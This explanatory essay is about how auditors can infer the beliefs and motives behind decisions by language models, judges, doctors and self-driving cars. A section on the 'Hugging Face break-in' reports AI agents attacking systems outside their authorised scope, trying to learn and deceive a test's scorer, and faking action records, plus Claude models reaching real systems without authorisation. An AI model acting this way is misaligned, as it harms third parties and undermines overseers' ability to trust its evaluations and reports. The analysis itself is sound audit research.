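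This result is useful to an auditor who can watch a model but has not seen its instructions. However, a perfect planner is an easy baseline to beat, especially on measures that heavily penalise ruling out a choice the model then makes. The transfers also carried over the inferred preferences and mistakes together. A model that often repeats its last action will probably do so in any game, so knowing this improves the predictions even if the inferred preferences are wrong. Fitting each game separately gives better evidence about the preferences. The preferences estimated from one game matched those estimated from another about as closely as the instructions did, and sometimes more closely.

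### What does a model expect the other player to do?

Abels and colleagues explained the game and gave the partner's rule in the prompt. Their analysis assumes that the language model understood and believed both, instead of inferring its beliefs.

Suppose a public goods game lasts two rounds, and the partner copies in round two whatever the model contributed in round one. Each token contributed returns 0.6 to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the other player. For each token it contributes in round one, the model therefore loses 0.4 immediately and gains 0.8 in round two. A selfish model will contribute everything in round one if it believes the partner will copy it, and nothing if it doesn't. The Preference-Behavior Model doesn't account for that doubt, so using it would probably lead an auditor to mistake the doubt for short-sightedness. The researchers warn that when partners are unknown,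 a model's wrong expectations could be mistaken for preferences.

Other work tries to infer those expectations. Abels and colleagues say that Xu and colleagues, in *Escaping the Nash Trap* (2026), used language models' choices in normal-form games to infer what the models assume about their opponents' reasoning. In these games, a table gives the payoffs for every combination of actions.

Researchers commonly describe such assumptions by level. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes the best response to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best response to level 1, and so on. In one well-known game, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random players average 50, so with many players a level-1 player says 33 and a level-2 player says 22.

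A model that answers 33 may have reached the limit of its planner, or it may be able to reason much further but believe that the others will answer at random. Many games don't even reveal a player's level, because if one action is best whatever the opponent does, every player above level 0 will take it. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses games in which each level leads to a different action, and tests four language models on them at depths of up to ten. These games identify the level but still don't show whether it comes from a planning limit or a belief about the other players.

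Changing the opponent could help, because a belief about an opponent should change when the opponent does. *CHBench* (2025) tested six models on fifteen games and found that each model's level stayed much the same against different opponents, which it presents as a sign that the measurement is reliable. If the models could tell the opponents apart, this stability also suggests that the levels reflect the models' own limits or fixed habits more than any judgement about their opponents.

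A language model may judge its opponent badly even when it tries to. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models had to work out from an opponent's past moves which of two types it was. They could do each step separately but failed when they had to combine them.

### Choices made for someone else

When a language model acts as an agent for a customer, its choices may not reveal what the customer wants. *The Delegation Blind Spot* gives the example of two customers whose agents book the same hotel, one because it is quiet and the other because it is near a meeting. The hotel company cannot tell from these bookings whether to pay for soundproofing or better transport.

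The paper tested this with two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, which made 4,800 choices for invented customers with known priorities. An analyst who saw only summaries of the choices then tried to work out which of two improvements a group of customers would value more. The evidence was inconclusive in all 36 cases. Mini chose the best option 73% of the time and Nano 56%, but even the evidence from a simulated agent that always chose correctly was inconclusive in every case.

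In a smaller follow-up, the analyst could settle seven of nine comparisons by reading the priorities from the customers' instructions. Asking the language models to report those priorities settled only three, even though every report was correct, because the method had to allow for possible errors. The paper is about customers' goals, not the agents' own, but it gives an auditor of agents a reason to keep the original instructions. Without them, the auditor has to separate what the customer wanted from what the agent valued and from the agent's mistakes.

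### How far behind are the tested models?

None of these studies tested the leading language models of late 2026. The largest model that The Alignment Auditor tested was a Llama 3.1 model from 2024. The models that played the social dilemmas were recent, but small enough for a university group to run on its own computers. The two GPT-5.4 models were the cheaper versions of their generation.

Some findings have changed between model generations. Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, compared three standard models with three trained to reason before answering. The standard models showed little strategic reasoning, while the reasoning models often matched or exceeded people. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, tested 22 models and also found that reasoning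 models performed best. An auditor who interpreted a newer model using the level of strategic reasoning inferred for an older one could mistake a deliberate move for an error.

It is less clear whether the methods will work better on larger models. In the Alignment Auditor's experiments, increasing model size from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters improved the accuracy of the inferred reward by two percentage points for toxicity and by less than half a point for helpfulness.

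The tasks in these audits are also out of date. The audited models wrote about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, played at most five rounds of a game or picked one of four products. The leading models of late 2026 work as agents on software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An auditor of such an agent would have thousands of actions to examine, but would also have to infer what the agent believed about its files, its tools and the people it was working for. In the games, the researchers could avoid that problem by writing the rules into the prompt.

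## What more is needed before acting on an inferred motive in a high-stakes case?

How sure an auditor has to be depends on whether someone will use the finding to improve a service, restrict an automated system or blame a person. A hospital that wrongly suspects a doctor of underestimating the risk of cancer loses very little by giving the doctor a risk calculator, but dismissing the doctor on the same suspicion may end an innocent person's career.

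The rule for ordering a biopsy works here too. If p is the probability that the inferred motive is right, someone should act on it when

p ÷ (1 − p) ≥ (harm of acting if it is wrong) ÷ (benefit of acting if it is right)

If an unnecessary calculator costs a tenth of what a necessary one is worth, the hospital should supply it even when p is 9%. If punishing an innocent doctor does ten times as much harm as punishing a guilty one does good, p has to be at least 91%. These ratios are invented, and each institution has to choose its own.

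Some remedies don't depend on the motive. In the simulation by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, release quotas reduced the racial disparity in bail without anyone knowing what caused it. A regulator can likewise restrict an AI system because of what it did, but needs to know more about the system's beliefs and goals to predict what it would do elsewhere.

### From a group of judges to one judge

Rambachan found that at least 20% of New York's busiest bail judges make systematic prediction mistakes. An auditor would find it harder to justify disciplining a particular judge, because that figure describes the group. Suppose 40 of a city's 200 judges make systematic mistakes, and a test catches 60% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. The test would flag 32 judges, 8 of them wrongly.

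| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who make systematic mistakes | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Judges who do not | 8 | 152 | 160 |
| All | 32 | 168 | 200 |

Eight of the 32 flagged judges, or 25%, are innocent, so a flagged judge is 75% likely to be at fault. Someone who confused the 25% with the test's 5% error rate would put that likelihood at 95%. A 75% likelihood is plenty for offering all 32 judges regular reports on what happened to the people they released, but too low for a punishment that needs 91%.

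The share of flagged judges who are innocent also depends on how common the mistakes are. If only ten of the 200 judges made them, the same test would flag about six of the ten and nine or ten of the other 190, so about 61% of the flagged judges would be innocent.

A second test could help a lot if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. It would then flag about 14 of the 24 judges who make mistakes and, on average, fewer than one of the eight who don't, so under 3% of the judges who failed both tests would be innocent. But suppose the first test flagged a judge for being lenient to parents, and the files don't mention their children. That judge would fail again on more files of the same kind. The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as transcripts of what lawyers said at the hearings.

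A judge who makes systematic mistakes may still have decided a given case correctly. The typical New York judge who failed the test decided most cases in a way that fitted accurate beliefs and consistent goals. A defendant who wants to overturn one decision therefore needs evidence about that decision.

### From past conditions to new ones

A regulator often has to decide whether to allow an AI system into a setting where nobody has tested it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much past behaviour can reveal about what such a system would do there.

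Several assumptions make the auditor's task easier. The AI's beliefs about what each decision does in the original setting are correct, and it always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility. The auditor knows the AI's utility function and has data on the results of every available decision. The auditor therefore already knows the AI's goal and lacks only the AI's beliefs about how the world would work under other conditions.

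Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Of every 100 patients in the records, 40 have good blood pressure. All 40 do well if they get A, and 20 of them do well if they get B. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure.

The data don't show how the other 60 patients in the records would have responded to either treatment if the drug had corrected their poor blood pressure. Treatment A looks like the obvious choice, but the AI may believe that all of these patients would do well, or that none would.

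| | Fewest patients out of 100 that the AI might expect to do well | Most |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 40 | 100 |
| Treatment B | 20 | 80 |

An AI that expects 40 successes from treatment A and 80 from treatment B will choose B. Its past decisions could be identical to those of an AI that expects 100 successes from A and 20 from B, so the auditor can't predict from those decisions which treatment it will choose.

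Bellot and colleagues proved exactly when an auditor can rule a decision out. In the simplest case, where the AI sees nothing about the individual patient, the auditor can rule out treatment B if and only if

P(good blood pressure and does well, given A) + P(good blood pressure and does badly, given B) > 1

Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If 70 of the 100 patients had already had good blood pressure, with the same success rates, the sum would have been 0.7 + 0.35 = 1.05, and the auditor could have ruled out B. When the treatments don't affect blood pressure, the sum can't exceed one unless more than half of the patients already had good blood pressure. So the auditor can make a firm prediction only if much of the old data came from conditions like the new ones.

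A regulator may only need to rule out the dangerous decision. Data from several settings can make this possible when data from one setting isn't enough. But if the AI learns that something has changed without learning how, the auditor can't rule out any decision.

The prediction also gets weaker as the assumptions become more realistic. Under the original assumptions, the AI might expect A to do worse than B by as many as 40 patients in 100. If the AI's beliefs about the original setting can be wrong by up to ten percentage points, this maximum rises to 55. If the AI pursues a goal of its own that agrees with the hospital's measure of health at least 90% of the time when that measure is good, it rises to 64. If the auditor knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the hospital's, the AI's past behaviour does not rule out any difference between A and B, however large.

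These limits cover every belief that fits the records, including some odd ones. An auditor can narrow the limits by assuming, for example, that no hidden cause affects both blood pressure and recovery. Good blood pressure would then help the other 60 patients as much as it helped the first 40, and an AI that believed this would choose A. But the auditor would have to show that the AI believes the assumption, not only that it is true.

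Bellot and colleagues also asked whether an AI's behaviour can reveal if it believes that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, such as a different race or sex. They proved that no amount of behaviour is enough to determine this. An auditor can still measure whether a system treats groups differently, but can't infer from its decisions alone that it considered those decisions unfair.

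### What the law means by intention

Blame often depends on intention, which is not the same as an inferred utility. Criminal law commonly distinguishes purpose from knowledge. Roughly, people act with purpose if they are trying to bring about a result, and with knowledge if they are practically certain it will follow, whether or not they want it.

Suppose two drivers are late, and driving straight over a pedestrian crossing is worth 20 units to each. The callous driver thinks a collision is 99% likely and regards it as a loss of 10 units. The optimistic driver thinks it is 1% likely and regards it as a loss of 990. Both expect to lose 9.9 units, so both drive on. Neither has the purpose of hitting anyone, but the callous driver acts with knowledge and the optimistic one does not. The choice alone doesn't show which driver is in court, so a prosecutor would need separate evidence of what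 the driver believed.

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a way to measure evidence of intention in software, where an auditor can examine the whole policy instead of a sample of decisions. They argue that the law could plausibly hold manufacturers to a higher standard when their systems cause harm intentionally than when they cause it through negligence or by accident.

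For a self-driving car that hit someone, the auditor calculates the chance of a collision under the car's own policy. The auditor also finds the highest and lowest chances that any reasonable policy would have produced in the same situation. Two numbers follow:

intention-quotient = (car's chance − lowest chance) ÷ (highest chance − lowest chance)

scope of agency = highest chance − lowest chance

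If the safest policy gives a 10% chance of a collision, the most dangerous gives 90% and the car's own policy gives 70%, the quotient is 0.75 and the scope is 0.8. On sheet ice, the chance might range only from 85% under the safest policy to 95% under the most dangerous. A quotient of 0.75 would then mean little, because the car could hardly affect whether it collided. *Towards Responsible AI*, a 2025 work that uses the same quotient, calls the scope "agency".

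The researchers required a scope of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. Above that threshold, they counted a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. In their simulation, a car hit a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocked the view. The quotient was 0.73 and the scope only 0.18, so the collision itself was inconclusive.

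They next generated similar scenarios by changing how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. They kept adding scenarios until the averages crossed the thresholds or they reached 100.

| Driving program | Scenarios used | Intention-quotient | Scope of agency | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence of intention |
| 2 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | not enough evidence |
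| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence against intention |

The extra scenarios were useful because the researchers could not confidently tell the programs apart using the original collision alone. However, an auditor should choose the scenarios in advance, because someone who keeps adding them until the result is decisive may stop at a result that looks decisive only by chance.

A high quotient means the car drove almost as dangerously as it could have. A car whose goal was to hit the pedestrian would drive this way, but so might one whose only goal was speed, or one whose camera didn't recognise pedestrians. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that without knowing the agent's beliefs, they can claim only "incomplete evidence" of intention. In legal terms, their first program may have acted with purpose, with knowledge or with neither.

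Another scenario could distinguish between some of these explanations. Suppose the car can clearly detect the pedestrian and has a free lane that is just as fast. A car whose only goal is speed would have no reason to hit the pedestrian, but one whose goal is a collision still would.

### Reasons, reasoning and the Hugging Face break-in

Evidence other than actions can show more directly what a decision-maker believed. Doctors leave notes, judges give reasons, and many language models write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look for its beliefs there. None of this evidence is conclusive, since people can invent reasons afterwards and, as Okcu and colleagues found, a language model may not act on what it knows. But it can help distinguish between explanations that fit the same actions.

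In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI at first reported that the agents did it to steal solutions to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents joined the attack and that they instead mainly seemed to want to know how the test's automatic scorer worked.

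An auditor who saw only the attack could not have told these motives apart, because agents with either one might search the same private data. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They asked AI systems to classify the reasons, sometimes several per agent, given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
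|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Assignment by another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of these agents, and solutions or records for about 30%.

The agents' beliefs help explain why the scorer mattered so much. They had already found a way to produce the answers the test asked for, but thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. An auditor who assumed the agents' beliefs were accurate would struggle to explain why they didn't submit the answers they had.

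In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR also found that agents often recognised that what they were doing was not intended. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that decided attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. This suggests that clearer instructions alone would not have prevented the attack.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four other incidents in which a false belief may have mattered more. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. If Claude believed the instructions, it may have thought the systems it entered were not real. An auditor would need to check the transcripts for evidence of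 what Claude believed, because it could have noticed signs that the instructions were wrong.

METR's investigators call their answers about the motive preliminary. They didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, and they say the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. If the AI classifier wrongly put 15 of the 100 agents in the scorer group instead of the solutions group, the two motives were actually equally common.

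The investigators also had doubts about the classifier. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that the classifier had misled them, although they noticed no specific lies.

At least 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of actions, though all the fakes METR found were small experiments. The agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning and wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, which is some reason to trust the reasoning they wrote down. However, a decision-maker that knows about an audit may act to mislead the auditor.

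METR could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. An experiment could have tested the inferred motive by running new copies of the model in a sealed copy of the same environment and telling them that the scorer didn't read transcripts. If the agents had wanted information about the scorer only to get around a transcript check, most of the new copies should have lost interest in the attack.

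OpenAI had good reason to restrict the model whichever motive was the main one, since hundreds of its agents had attacked another company. But OpenAI's engineers need to know the motive to prevent a repeat, and METR's evidence is strong enough to suggest some changes worth trying. For example, they could remove the impossible tasks, which had pushed many agents to look for ways to cheat. The evidence is much less useful for blaming anyone at OpenAI, because an agent's motive doesn't show what its developers knew or intended, and METR did not examine the company's safeguards.

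### An audit report on one decision

The following report is about an invented case like the one that opened the discussion of audits. A doctor decided against a prostate biopsy for a man who turned out to have cancer.

**Facts.** The hospital's risk calculator, which the doctor did not use, puts the patient's risk at 20%. The hospital regards a missed cancer as six times as bad as a needless biopsy, so it wants doctors to offer a biopsy when the risk is about 14% or more. In other cases, this doctor has usually ordered a biopsy once the true risk reached 25%. A colleague diagnosed the cancer two years later.

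**Explanations that fit.** The first two are "as-if" descriptions of the doctor's general pattern, and the others concern this patient.

| Explanation | What it assumes | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor judged the risk correctly but regards a missed cancer as only three times as bad as a needless biopsy. | The doctor believed the risk was about 20%. | A note from before the decision puts the risk at 11%. |
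| The doctor shares the hospital's values but thought the odds of cancer were half what they were. | The doctor believed the risk was about 11%. | A note from before the decision puts the risk at 20%. |
| The doctor saw a reassuring sign that is missing from the file. | The sign existed, and the doctor knew about it in time. | A complete recording of the consultation and everything the doctor had read contains no such sign. |
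| The patient refused a biopsy. | The doctor offered one. | The recording shows that the doctor never mentioned it. |
| No biopsy was available. | The doctor had no other clinic to use. | The booking system shows free appointments that week. |
| The doctor misread the test result. | The doctor would have ordered a biopsy after reading it correctly. | The doctor's notes give the correct result and a reason for waiting. |

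The later cancer diagnosis is poor evidence of a mistaken belief or a wrong goal, because one in five patients with a 20% risk has cancer. It does make it less likely that a reassuring sign explains the decision. Suppose the auditor initially gave that explanation a probability of 40%, and that such a sign would have cut the risk from 20% to 5%. If the cancer was already there at the time of the decision, the diagnosis reduces the probability of the explanation to about 14%.

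To improve the service, the hospital should give the doctor the calculator now. This costs little and would help distinguish the first two explanations. If the problem is a false belief, the calculator should lead the doctor to start ordering biopsies for patients with risks between 14% and 25%.

A colleague should review the doctor's decisions about patients in that range until it is clear whether the doctor has a false belief or different values. The review protects patients in either case.

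The evidence doesn't support any disciplinary action against the doctor. Even if the doctor's later decisions showed a habit of underestimating risk, this patient might still have refused the biopsy. The auditor should talk to the patient and read the consultation notes before fitting any more models.
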